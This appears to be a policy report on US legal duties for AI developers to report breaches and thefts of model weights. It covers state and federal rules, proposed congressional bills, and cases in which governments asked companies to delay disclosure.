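OpenAI stores the conversations of people all over the United States and sells its models to the Pentagon. Either activity can require a company to report a breach even when no AI or investor law does. The SEC's four-day rule, for example, doesn't bind OpenAI because the company isn't publicly listed. Data and contract duties depend on what data a system holds and whom the company serves, so whether a model theft must be reported may depend on which server the model was copied from.

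### State breach-notification laws

California passed the first breach-notification law in 2002, and every state now has one. The law of the state where an affected person lives generally applies, so a San Francisco company that loses a national customer list has to follow about 50 statutes.

Most of these laws protect a person's name combined with another detail from a fixed list. California's list includes Social Security and driving-licence numbers, bank or card numbers with any code needed to use them, medical and health-insurance information, and biometric data such as fingerprints. An email address with a working password also counts, even without a name. Encrypted data generally doesn't count unless the thief also took the key.

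The company must notify the affected people and, in many states, the Attorney General. California requires notice to the Attorney General when a breach affects more than 500 residents. Since January 2026, it has given companies 30 days from discovery to notify people. New York also allows 30 days and Texas 60, while many states require only notice without unreasonable delay. Some states excuse a company that reasonably concludes that misuse is unlikely, but California doesn't.

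These lists cover stolen chat logs unevenly. If an intruder copied chatbot conversations along with the names on the accounts, every state's law would cover a user who had pasted in a tax return containing a Social Security number. A user who had described her depression would probably be covered in California, where medical information includes a person's mental condition, but not in a state that protects only identity and financial numbers. A user who had confessed to an affair or uploaded a confidential business plan would probably not be covered in any state. The company would also have to work out which users are covered. Software can easily find nine-digit numbers, but finding every mention of an illness in millions of conversations is much harder, so a cautious developer might notify everyone.

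Much of the data on a developer's servers belongs to other businesses that build products on its models. In California, a company that holds personal information for someone else must tell the owner immediately after discovering a breach, and the owner then notifies the people affected. A developer could therefore have to notify hundreds of corporate customers long before the public learns of the breach.

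These laws would almost never cover the theft of model weights. Since 2025, California's general privacy act has recognised that an AI system capable of producing someone's personal information can contain it, but the state's breach-notification law has its own definition of personal information, which doesn't mention AI. Even if a court read the breach-notification law the same way, the developer would struggle to work out whose details the model had memorised, and so whom to notify.

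If poor security leads to the theft of unencrypted data on the list, California residents can sue for fixed damages of roughly $100 to $800 each. A developer that lost the Social Security numbers of a million Californians could face claims of at least $100 million. By comparison, the maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million for failing to report a theft of model weights that causes a death.

### Defense Department contracts

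Most Defense Department contracts include the clause DFARS 252.204-7012, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), which requires contractors to report a cyber incident to the department within 72 hours of discovering it. An incident includes a "potentially adverse effect" on a system, so contractors can't wait for proof that data has left. JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’* lists the clause among those that the recent rewriting of procurement rules left unchanged.

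The duty mainly protects "covered defense information", which is unclassified information that law or government policy restricts and that the department supplied, or the contractor collected or produced, for the contract. The contractor must report any incident that affects this information or a system that holds it. It must then keep copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days, hand over any malicious software it has isolated, and give the department access for a forensic investigation if asked. The department may share what it learns with law enforcement and counterintelligence agencies.

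*Subpart 204.73*, the accompanying instructions for officials, says that a report is not by itself evidence of inadequate security. Hiding an incident is riskier than reporting it, because the Department of Justice has said since 2021 that it will use the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages, against contractors who knowingly fail to report incidents.

Most of the leading American developers have worked for the Pentagon. In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed agreements worth up to $200 million each to build prototypes for the military, according to documents described in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). In May 2026 the department agreed to use tools from SpaceX (xAI's owner), OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and the start-up Reflection on its classified networks (Valinsky, 2026, *Pentagon strikes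 deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic*). TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* also lists Oracle. In August, Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the department's general-purpose AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

The Pentagon will probably have less right to be told about a breach at Anthropic as its contracts with the company end. It labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic is fighting the label in court. By September about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved from Anthropic's models to other companies', an official said in Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*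 (2026).

The 72-hour clause doesn't apply to all Pentagon work. Contracts solely for off-the-shelf products are exempt. OpenAI's 2025 prototype deal was an "other transaction", a flexible kind of agreement that includes the standard clauses only if the parties write them in. A developer with no direct contract can still acquire the duty as a subcontractor, because the clause passes down to any supplier that handles covered defence information.

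Even where the clause applies, it doesn't cover most model weights. Developers normally train a general model for commercial sale, on research computers that hold no defence information, so the theft of weights from those computers would not involve a covered system. The clause could cover a version tuned for the military if the department restricted its distribution, because it covers controlled technical information that a contractor develops for the contract, including software and data sets.

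A developer could also discover that its weights were stolen while investigating another theft. If an intruder steals a defence document from a developer's covered system, the developer must report that and check any other systems on its network that the intruder may have reached. It might then find that the intruder also copied its newest model. It is less clear that the report would have to mention the model, since the check is meant to find compromised defence information.

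The clause covers only unclassified systems. Contractors cleared to hold classified material follow the rules of the National Industrial Security Program, which require an immediate report of a cyber incident on a classified system. They also require a contractor to promptly report in writing to the FBI any actual, probable or possible espionage at any of its locations. That wording isn't limited to classified information, so a cleared developer with reason to suspect that a foreign state had copied its weights from an ordinary commercial server would arguably have to tell the FBI, even if nobody was hurt and no defence data was involved. If the developer concluded that the intruder was a private individual, as OpenAI did in 2023, the duty would probably not arise. Outsiders can't easily tell which developers have this duty, because a company that only supplies software for the government's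 own classified machines may not need clearance for its offices.

### Cloud services for federal agencies

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) sets security requirements for cloud services that federal agencies use. Its procedures have long required providers to notify affected agencies within one hour of identifying a suspected or confirmed incident. Few companies know much about an intrusion after an hour, so the first notice may contain little detail.

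The duty covers the part of the provider's system that FedRAMP has assessed, known as the authorisation boundary. Model weights can be inside it, because a copy of the model must run on the servers that answer an agency's questions. The provider would have an hour to report the theft of that copy, but FedRAMP would not require a report if someone stole an identical file from the developer's research computers, unless the intruder also threatened the government service.

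The provider is often a cloud company that hosts the developer's model, such as Microsoft or Amazon. The cloud company then has to notify the agencies, and the developer has to rely on its contract to learn of a breach. The Defense Department's clause also requires a contractor that stores covered defence information with an outside cloud company to choose one that meets FedRAMP's "Moderate" standard or an equivalent and follows the clause's reporting rules.

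A broader contracting rule, proposed in 2023, would require any federal agency's technology suppliers to report an incident within eight hours. The government expected to finalise it in September 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Expects Final CIRCIA Rule in September* (2026).

### The 2022 critical-infrastructure act

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) would come closest to a general federal duty, but companies don't yet have to comply with it. Congress left the details to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which published a draft rule in April 2024. CISA then missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and its own target of May 2026, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). It sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and the rule was still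 under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects the rule to take effect in early 2027. Until then, private companies can report to CISA voluntarily.

Companies covered by the rule will have 72 hours to report a substantial incident from when they reasonably believe it has happened. In the Monday-night alarm example, the clock would start on Thursday. Companies will have 24 hours to report a ransom payment, and under the draft this applies even if the attack wasn't serious enough to report (Mondaq, *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*, 2026). The act's definition of a ransomware attack includes extortion that threatens the confidentiality of data. If the developer in the example paid the extortionist who sent it part of its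 weights, it would therefore probably have to tell CISA by the next day.

Information technology is one of the 16 critical-infrastructure sectors, though AI is not. Under the 2024 draft, a company in any of those sectors is covered if it is too big to count as a small business. For software publishers, the limit is $47 million in annual receipts, which the leading developers exceed. Companies that operate large data centres would probably be covered too. A young laboratory with little revenue might fall below the limit, but the draft also covers companies of any size that meet certain criteria, such as knowingly supplying information technology to the federal government. Defence contractors bound by the 72-hour clause are also covered. They number about 72,000, the largest single group, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*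 (2026).

The final rule may be narrower than CISA's draft, which the agency estimated would cover 316,000 organisations. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* says both industry and Congress objected to that breadth. CISA held four days of public meetings in June 2026, and *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) interprets them as a sign that the text would change. Large technology companies seem unlikely to be excluded entirely, but a start-up that only trains models might be.

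To be reportable, a theft of weights would also have to be substantial. Under the draft, an incident is substantial if it involves a substantial loss of confidentiality, a serious effect on safety, a major disruption of the business, or unauthorised access through a compromised supplier. If the stolen file is the company's most valuable possession, the developer would have only a weak argument that the loss is not substantial, even if all its systems still work. Avoiding reporting would be harder still if the thief got in through a compromised cloud provider, because the draft treats such access as substantial in itself.

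The act tries to protect companies that report incidents by exempting their reports from public-records law and barring regulators from using the reports to punish them. CISA can subpoena information from a company only if it suspects the company failed to report an incident, and the Attorney General can go to court to enforce the subpoena.

### Executive Order 14110

For just over a year, a federal order directly addressed the security of model weights. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry. The order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that the state laws now use. Developers had to tell the federal government who owned and possessed these models' weights, how they protected the weights and the training process, and the results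 of safety tests.

The order set no deadline for reporting a theft, but it did require companies to report who possessed their model weights. A company that knew someone had copied its weights should therefore have disclosed the theft in its next report, if it answered honestly, though perhaps months later. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly but never finalised the rule.

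President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to review actions taken under the old order and undo any that conflicted with the new policy. It contained no reporting duty. Since then the government has mostly tested models under voluntary agreements with developers. No binding federal rule on the security of model weights appears to have replaced Biden's, although several bills in Congress would create one.

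### What each rule would catch

| Rule | Weights | Source code and methods | Internal messages | Customer data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State breach-notification laws | Almost never | No | Only if they contain listed personal details | Listed details only, so some chat logs |
| Defense Department clause, where a contract includes it | Only on a covered system, or if restricted and made for the military | Same as for weights | If they contain covered defence information | Covered defence information |
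| Espionage reports by cleared contractors | Arguably, if the company suspects a foreign state | Same as for weights | Same as for weights | Same as for weights |
| FedRAMP | Only copies inside the government service | Only if stored inside the government service | Only if stored inside the government service | Federal agencies' data |
| 2022 infrastructure act, as drafted and not yet in force | Probably | Probably, if the loss is substantial | Possibly | Probably, if the loss is substantial |
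| Executive Order 14110, revoked in January 2025 | Indirectly, through reports on who possessed them | No | No | No |

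## Proposed US federal reporting duties

Two House bills introduced in mid-2026 would require AI developers to report the theft of their model weights to the US Commerce Department, even if nobody had been hurt. Neither had become law by early December. The bills differ most on how officials could use a report. Under one, a report could help the government penalise the company for poor security, while the other mostly rules that out.

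In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft for comment called the Great American AI Act. It would have blocked state AI laws for three years, and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, then proposed a separate bill that deals only with reporting, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill drawn from their draft, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. This bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), numbered H.R. 9925.

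| | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Developers the Commerce Secretary designates |
| When weights are involved | Unauthorised access, modification or exfiltration | Unauthorised access, theft, or an attempt with a credible prospect of success |
| Deadline | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief |
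| Use of the report against the company | Allowed | Mostly barred |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, each day counting separately | $2 million per violation, each day counting separately |
| State reporting laws | Blocked | Left in place |

### What would count

The FRONTIER Act defines almost the same four kinds of critical safety incident as California but omits the wording about death or bodily injury. This omission also makes the 24-hour rule for imminent danger, which the bill shares with the states, more useful. A developer that learned a terrorist group had a copy of its model would have to call the police even if no one had been hurt yet.

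The bill would also cover young laboratories better. Unlike the state fines, the federal penalty would apply whatever the company earned.

The drawback is that the bill sets no minimum threshold for "unauthorized access", so companies would also have to report the trivial lapses that the injury condition excludes from state reports. Officials could set the format of reports, but the bill doesn't clearly let them exempt trivial cases. Facing a possible fine of $1 million a day, a cautious company might report everything, or quietly widen its list of authorised staff to have less to report.

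Moran's bill would cover fewer companies but more kinds of event. The Commerce Secretary would have 180 days to write rules identifying the models that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety, and nobody would have to report until those rules were written. Designated developers would then have to report incidents and some dangerous capabilities, including a model's ability to help people build biological weapons.

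They would also have to report a near miss if luck, rather than their own safeguards, prevented a serious incident. Suppose an intruder reached the weights and began copying them, but an unrelated power cut ended the connection. The company would have to report the attempt even though it lost nothing, and the near-miss clause might also cover it. Such a report could be more useful than one about a completed theft, because officials could warn other developers while the intruder was still trying.

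Neither bill would clearly have covered the 2023 theft from OpenAI's staff forum. The FRONTIER Act covers the theft of weights but not of source code or training methods. Moran's definition of weights is slightly wider because it includes "other internal artifacts" that are sufficient to reproduce a model. This might cover a complete set of training code and data, but is very unlikely to cover a collection of staff posts. The Secretary could add categories by rule.

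### What officials could do with a report

Reports under the FRONTIER Act would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill does not bar the government from using a report against the company that sent it, and several other provisions would give officials reason to do so. Like the state laws, the bill would require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers the security of their weights. A report of a theft might therefore be the first evidence that a company had violated its framework, and the daily penalty for that would be the same as for failing to report.

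State attorneys general could ask to receive the reports and could also sue, although a federal case over the same violations would put theirs on hold. After an incident, the Under Secretary could order a new outside assessment of a very large developer, defined as one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could suspend its development or use, but this would not stop someone who had stolen the model from running it.

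Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, nobody could use a report as evidence against the company in a civil or criminal case or obtain it through a lawsuit, and governments could not use the information to regulate the company or take enforcement action against it. Sending the report would not waive trade-secret protection or legal privilege, and the bill exempts reports from federal and state public-records laws. The FRONTIER Act makes reports confidential and limits which officials can see them, but its only express exemption from the federal public-records law is for outside assessors' reports and related material. A company could probably still rely on that law's existing protection for confidential business information.

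Moran's bar has three exceptions:

- Officials could use a report to respond to or prevent a risk to national security or public safety.
- They could use it to enforce the reporting duty itself.
- Anyone could still hold the company liable for the underlying incident with information obtained independently of the report.

Suppose a company reported that a model had been stolen from a server protected by a shared password. Under the FRONTIER Act, government lawyers could quote that admission in court. Under Moran's bill, officials could pass it to the FBI and warn other developers about the weakness, but they couldn't cite it in a case about the company's security. They might obtain the server's logs instead, since the company didn't create those solely for the report. The company would argue that nobody would have known to ask for the logs without the report. The bill doesn't resolve that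 dispute, which could determine whether a careless developer faced any consequences.

The first exception might also be very broad. An agency that ordered a company to tighten its security after a theft could say it was preventing a risk to the public, while the company could say it was being regulated on the basis of its own report.

Neither bill explains its choice, but the reasons are fairly easy to infer. The FRONTIER Act sets up a system of supervision, with published promises, annual audits and penalties, and it would be odd to make regulators ignore the clearest evidence that a promise had failed. Its supporters can expect the threat of enforcement to make companies spend more on security before a theft. Moran's bill contains no security standards to enforce. It treats the report as a warning to the government, which is more useful if the company includes its suspicions about the intruder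 and the mistake that let them in. The bill asks for those details, and a company that feared a lawsuit would have its lawyers remove them.

The 2022 critical-infrastructure act makes a similar bargain, as does a newer Republican proposal. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. The board could not enforce rules, and nobody would face liability based on its findings. Neither bill's wording can show whether such protection makes companies report more.

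Both bills would penalize companies for not reporting much more heavily than state laws do. If each day of not reporting counted as a separate violation, a company that hid a theft for a year could face up to $365 million under the FRONTIER Act and $730 million under Moran's bill. Moran's bill gives companies more protection if they report and a larger penalty if they don't. Even the larger penalty is less than 0.1 per cent of the value of a company worth $1 trillion, and the company would face it only if someone discovered that it had hidden the theft.

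### The dispute over state laws

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would preempt state law by barring states from adopting or enforcing any law that puts "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, or incident reporting. The section specifically lists reports of unauthorised access to weights and their exfiltration. The ban has no end date, whereas the June draft limited it to three years. States could still enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers, such as their rules on stolen personal data.

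For stolen weights, the public would lose little at first, because the federal duty would be stronger than the state ones. The danger is that states could no longer fill gaps in the federal rules. The ban protects every AI developer, including those below the 10^26 threshold, which would have no federal duty to report. It would probably also stop states from requiring reports of stolen training methods, although the FRONTIER Act doesn't require such reports itself. The effect on the laws already passed in California, New York and Illinois is less clear. Their defenders could argue that obligations already in force are not "new", but the bill forbids states to "enforce" as well as to adopt, which suggests that its drafters had existing laws in mind.

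Technology companies want one national rule. Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told a panel on 1 December that differing state requirements burden small businesses most, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The CCIA estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure rests on the association's own assumptions. Most of the projected savings are extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which has very little to do with whether developers report security breaches.

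The argument that state laws create a patchwork is weaker for incident reporting than for many other AI rules. The three state laws share the same definitions, and only the largest developers train models big enough to be covered. A company could send the same report to each state, although it would have to track different deadlines. The argument would be stronger if many more states adopted their own definitions.

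Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker in Utah, proposed a bill that would have given large developers 15 days to report safety incidents to a state office. It died in the Utah Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia plans to bring the bill back, but the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would ban much of it.

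Fiefia was one of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter against the June draft, warning that technology companies would use its three-year freeze in court to strike down state measures. He told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Keith attributes the three-year clause to the FRONTIER Act, but H.R. 9925 as introduced has no such limit, so Fiefia's objection applies to it with more force. On the same panel, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argued that Congress should match the strongest state protections and let courts sort out any direct conflicts.

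Trahan has since moved closer to the states' position. On 19 November she published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. The new version would also expand incident reporting, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It would add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help to build their successors. The full text, which should show what further incidents companies would have to report, had not appeared by 29 November.

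With a federal floor, someone has to decide which law is stricter, a problem that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises. New York can seek up to $3 million for a repeat violation, more than the FRONTIER Act's maximum for a single day, but it requires developers to report a theft of weights only after an injury. A court might compare the laws clause by clause or as a whole, and the two methods could give different answers.

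### Rival proposals and the next Congress

In October, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill among lawmakers. The bill would require covered developers to report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department and would override some state laws on incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Anthropic would be one of the covered developers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

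The second, the SAFE AI Act, exists only as an outline. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy released it on the same day as Trahan's summary. It would require incident reports and safety frameworks, with civil penalties. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

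None of these proposals is likely to pass before the current Congress ends in early January. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reports that in August Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pressing for a committee to amend and vote on the bill in September. Trahan was still rewriting it in November. Lawmakers often attach unfinished legislation to the annual defence bill, but the AI provisions they were promoting for this year's version were restrictions on chip exports. The hearings that Lau and colleagues list for early December were about the chip maker Nvidia, not incident reporting.

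Any bill that hasn't passed will have to start again in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. This makes a federal floor more likely and the original ban on state laws less likely. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Moran will co-chair a new House caucus on AI safety with Beyer and the Democrat George Whitesides. The caucus plans to help write bills and to advise Congress when AI systems malfunction or are compromised.

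But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans, and President Trump could still veto the bill. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which is hard to reconcile with a law that lets every state go further. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes bipartisan openings but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

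## When a government asks a company to delay or stay silent

Congress may eventually require developers to report stolen model weights within days. But officials who learn of a breach sometimes want the company to keep it secret from everyone else, at least for a while.

### Why an agency might want silence

Investigators often want to watch an intruder before the breach becomes public, because he may lead the FBI to other victims or to the server where he keeps the files. Once he reads about the break-in, he will probably delete his tools and disappear. If the server holds a stolen model, officials will want to seize it before he makes more copies.

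Agencies also want to protect their sources. The government may know about a break-in because it has an informant among the hackers or has got into their computers. If the victim announces it soon afterwards, the hackers may work out how it was discovered.

Publicity can also endanger other companies. If the intruder used an unfixed flaw in widely used software, describing the attack can help other criminals find the flaw. Officials may also want to avoid a diplomatic clash. If a company accuses a foreign state of stealing its model, its own government comes under pressure to respond, which it may not want to do a week before a summit.

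Silence can benefit the company as much as the government. It postpones lawsuits, awkward questions from customers and any fall in the share price, and it gives engineers time to fix the weakness. The company can also say later that investigators asked for the delay, which sounds much better than saying it wanted the delay itself. Officials may therefore find the company easy to persuade, while customers and other developers facing the same intruder have no say in the decision.

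### The formal American route

Item 1.05, the SEC's four-business-day rule, allows a delay if the Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose "a substantial risk to national security or public safety". The Department of Justice (2023) published guidelines on these delays shortly before the rule took effect.

The department considers whether announcing the breach would be dangerous, not whether the breach itself is. The theft of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon might gravely threaten the public, but the department should still refuse a delay if announcing the theft would not increase the danger. It expects that most companies can describe a breach in general enough terms to avoid the risk. According to LexBlog, many federal contractors had hoped the exception would broadly cover incidents connected with their government work, but the guidelines largely ended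 that hope.

The process has several steps:

1. The company contacts the FBI, directly or through another agency such as the Secret Service. It should do so as early as possible, even before it has decided whether the breach is material.
2. The FBI checks the company's account against its own records, consults other agencies and sends the request to the Department of Justice with an assessment.
3. The department decides. To postpone the announcement, it must notify the SEC in writing before the four business days run out.
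4. The first delay can last up to 30 days from the date the announcement was due.
5. The department can add up to 30 more days if the risk continues. Whoever wants the extension should ask at least five business days before the first period ends.
6. In "extraordinary circumstances" it can add a final period of up to 60 days. The SEC's rule allows this only for national security, not public safety.

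The maximum delay is therefore 120 days, unless the SEC grants more time by special order. Requesting a delay doesn't extend the filing deadline, so the company must still file on time if the department refuses or hasn't answered by then. The FBI warns on its request form that it will deny a request if the company doesn't report immediately after deciding to file. If the department notifies the company during a delay that the risk has passed, the company has four business days from that notice to file, according to Mondaq.

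The government can also start the process by asking the company whether it would agree to a delay. A determination allows the company to wait but doesn't require it to. It can cover only part of the announcement, so a developer might have to disclose a break-in but could withhold that the intruder had copied a model.

The guidelines limit the grounds for delay to cases in which an announcement would:

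- encourage more attacks using a technique for which there is no well-known defence;
- expose a system holding information the government considers sensitive to further attack;
- undermine repairs to a critical system;
- reveal a confidential source, national security information or sensitive police information;
- obstruct an operation against the hackers, such as an arrest or the seizure of their servers.

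Avoiding a diplomatic clash isn't on the list, so an official worried about one would probably have to ask informally. The last ground looks the most promising for stolen weights. In the Monday-night example, if the FBI had found the machine that received the data and was preparing to seize it, the case for a short delay would be strong. It would weaken once the seizure succeeded or the thief passed on the copy.

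Neither the Department of Justice nor the FBI appears to publish how many requests companies make or how many succeed. The best public evidence is a remark at a conference on 6 June 2024 by Matthew Olsen, then the official in charge of these decisions. Ervine (2024) reports in *Cybersecurity*, a post on a securities-law blog, that Olsen said the department had delayed disclosures "on a number of occasions" but gave no figures. A podcast summary, WSJ's *DOJ Assistant Attorney General on Fighting Cyber Threats*, uses the phrase "several times". AT&T had received its second determination the day before Olsen spoke, so if he was counting determinations, very few companies may have been involved.

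The financial-industry groups that petitioned the SEC to repeal Item 1.05 call the exception "complex and narrow" and say it interferes with police investigations, according to the copy of the petition published by SIFMA, one of the groups. A broader exception would help investigators, but it would also let more companies hide bad news for months.

### AT&T and F5

Two companies have said in their filings that they received a delay.

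| | AT&T | F5 |
|---|---|---|
| Company learned of the breach | 19 April 2024 | 9 August 2025 |
| Delay determinations | 9 May and 5 June 2024 | 12 September 2025 |
| Public filing | 12 July 2024 | 15 October 2025 |
| Time from learning to filing | 84 days | 67 days |

On 19 April 2024, AT&T learned that a hacker claimed to have copied its call logs from a cloud service. The copying continued until 25 April. AT&T's *Form 8-K* (2024) says the files recorded the calls and texts of nearly all its wireless customers over about six months of 2022 and one day in 2023. They showed which numbers had been in contact and how often, but not what anyone had said. The form gives 6 May as the date of the event, which is probably when AT&T decided that the breach was material. If so, AT&T had to announce it by 10 May, and the Justice Department's first determination that a delay was warranted came one day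 before that deadline.

It isn't clear who wanted the delay. KrebsOnSecurity (2024), a cybersecurity news site, reported that the FBI had asked for it. But the FBI statement it quotes says only that "all parties discussed" a possible delay, after AT&T reported the breach and before the company judged whether it was material.

The department hasn't publicly explained its decision. In August 2024 Senator Grassley (2024) wrote to the Attorney General asking why the department had kept the attack from the public for nearly two months, and whether the theft had affected the department. No reply appears to be public. Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that the FBI believed the stolen records included its own agents' call logs and was hurrying to protect informants. If so, the delay would fit one of the listed grounds, but the department would also have had its own interest in the delay it was deciding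 on.

By the time AT&T filed, the police had caught at least one person, and AT&T believed that the data was not publicly available. The delay may have helped with both, but AT&T didn't say so in the filing. During the delay, tens of millions of customers did not know that a criminal had a record of whom they had phoned.

F5's case is closer to the theft of an AI developer's secrets. F5 makes BIG-IP, equipment that manages and protects network traffic for large organisations. In its *Form 8-K* (2025), F5 said a state-backed intruder had long-term access to its systems and copied parts of BIG-IP's source code and information about flaws it had not yet disclosed. F5 said it was not aware that any of these flaws were critical or being exploited.

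The filing gives no reason for the delay. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, attributes it to law-enforcement considerations. F5 released security updates for its products on the day it filed, so the department may also have wanted to give the company time to prepare them. That would be one of the better reasons for silence, because customers could have done little about an undisclosed flaw without a fix. But if they had known of the breach, they could have searched their own networks for the intruder.

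Bloomberg Government's *US Warns of ‘Catastrophic’ Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025) reported that American and British agencies issued alerts the day the breach became public. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, ordered federal agencies to check their F5 equipment, as Senator Bill Cassidy noted in a letter to the company. These warnings came 67 days after F5 found the intruder, though agencies may have privately warned some important users earlier.

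The determination explains only about half of F5's silence, because more than a month passed before the department made it. The department has to act within four business days of the company's finding that a breach is material, so F5 probably made that finding no earlier than 8 September, 30 days after learning of the intruder. Hagens Berman, a law firm that represents shareholders and has an interest in finding fault, says it is investigating whether F5 should have filed sooner. A company that wants more time may get as much of it from a slow assessment as from a government delay.

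### Salt Typhoon

In 2024 hackers linked to the Chinese government got deep into American telephone networks, in a campaign known as Salt Typhoon. China denied involvement. The public learned of the breach from newspaper reports in late September and early October, and the FBI and CISA confirmed on 25 October that they were investigating.

On 13 November the two agencies said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information connected with court-ordered surveillance. Anne Neuberger, a White House official, said in December that the hackers had entered at least eight American telecom companies, a count later raised to nine. She said they had taken the records of a large number of people but had probably intercepted the calls and texts of fewer than 100.

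The authorities contacted people whose communications the hackers had targeted. According to press reports, most people whose call records the hackers had stolen had heard nothing by December. Jeff Greene of CISA said that month that officials could not predict when the companies would be rid of the hackers. He advised Americans to use encrypted messaging, which was sensible but did not tell them whether their records had been stolen.

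None of the big telephone companies appears to have announced the intrusion under Item 1.05 or mentioned a delay determination. AT&T told investors about a theft by criminals but apparently filed no similar notice about the espionage campaign the same year. The companies may simply have decided that the spying was immaterial, since customers kept paying and phone service continued.

### Informal requests and classified briefings

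A company needs the Attorney General's formal permission to stay silent about a breach only when the law requires it to announce one. If OpenAI, still a private company, discovered a theft of source code, an FBI agent could phone its lawyers and ask them to keep quiet. Such an informal request has no time limit, leaves no public record and needs no stated reason.

The company can refuse a government agent's request to delay or stay silent, because the request is not a legal order. The request also does not suspend legal deadlines, so a listed company that missed one because an agent asked it to wait would still have broken the rule. But a developer that wants the FBI's help, or sells to the Pentagon, has good reason to cooperate. If it stayed silent, outsiders could not later tell whether it was cooperating or hiding the breach unless the company or the agency explained.

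Classified briefings restrict a company more tightly. Officials may tell a few executives with security clearances who the intruder is and how the government knows. Those executives commit a crime if they share this information, even with their own security team, which may receive only a list of network addresses to block, with no explanation. The restriction doesn't normally cover what the company finds in its own logs, so a developer that confirms the break-in for itself can usually still announce it.

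Deciding what to disclose is harder when the company looked for a breach only because the government warned it. The Department of Justice says that an announcement is more likely to be dangerous in that case. A legal demand for information about an intruder can also come with an order to keep the demand secret, but such an order doesn't generally stop the company from disclosing the breach.

### Which other deadlines can wait

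A delay determination postpones only the announcement under Item 1.05. Other laws have their own exceptions, or none.

| Rule | Can an official's request postpone it? |
|---|---|
| State laws on stolen personal data | Usually, for notices to the people affected, if police say that notice would impede a criminal investigation |
| California, New York and Illinois AI safety laws | No express provision |
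| Defense Department contract clause | No, but the report goes to the government itself |
| EU data-protection law | Not for the report to the regulator; sometimes for notices to the people affected |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | No express provision, although the code allows late reports in "exceptional circumstances" |

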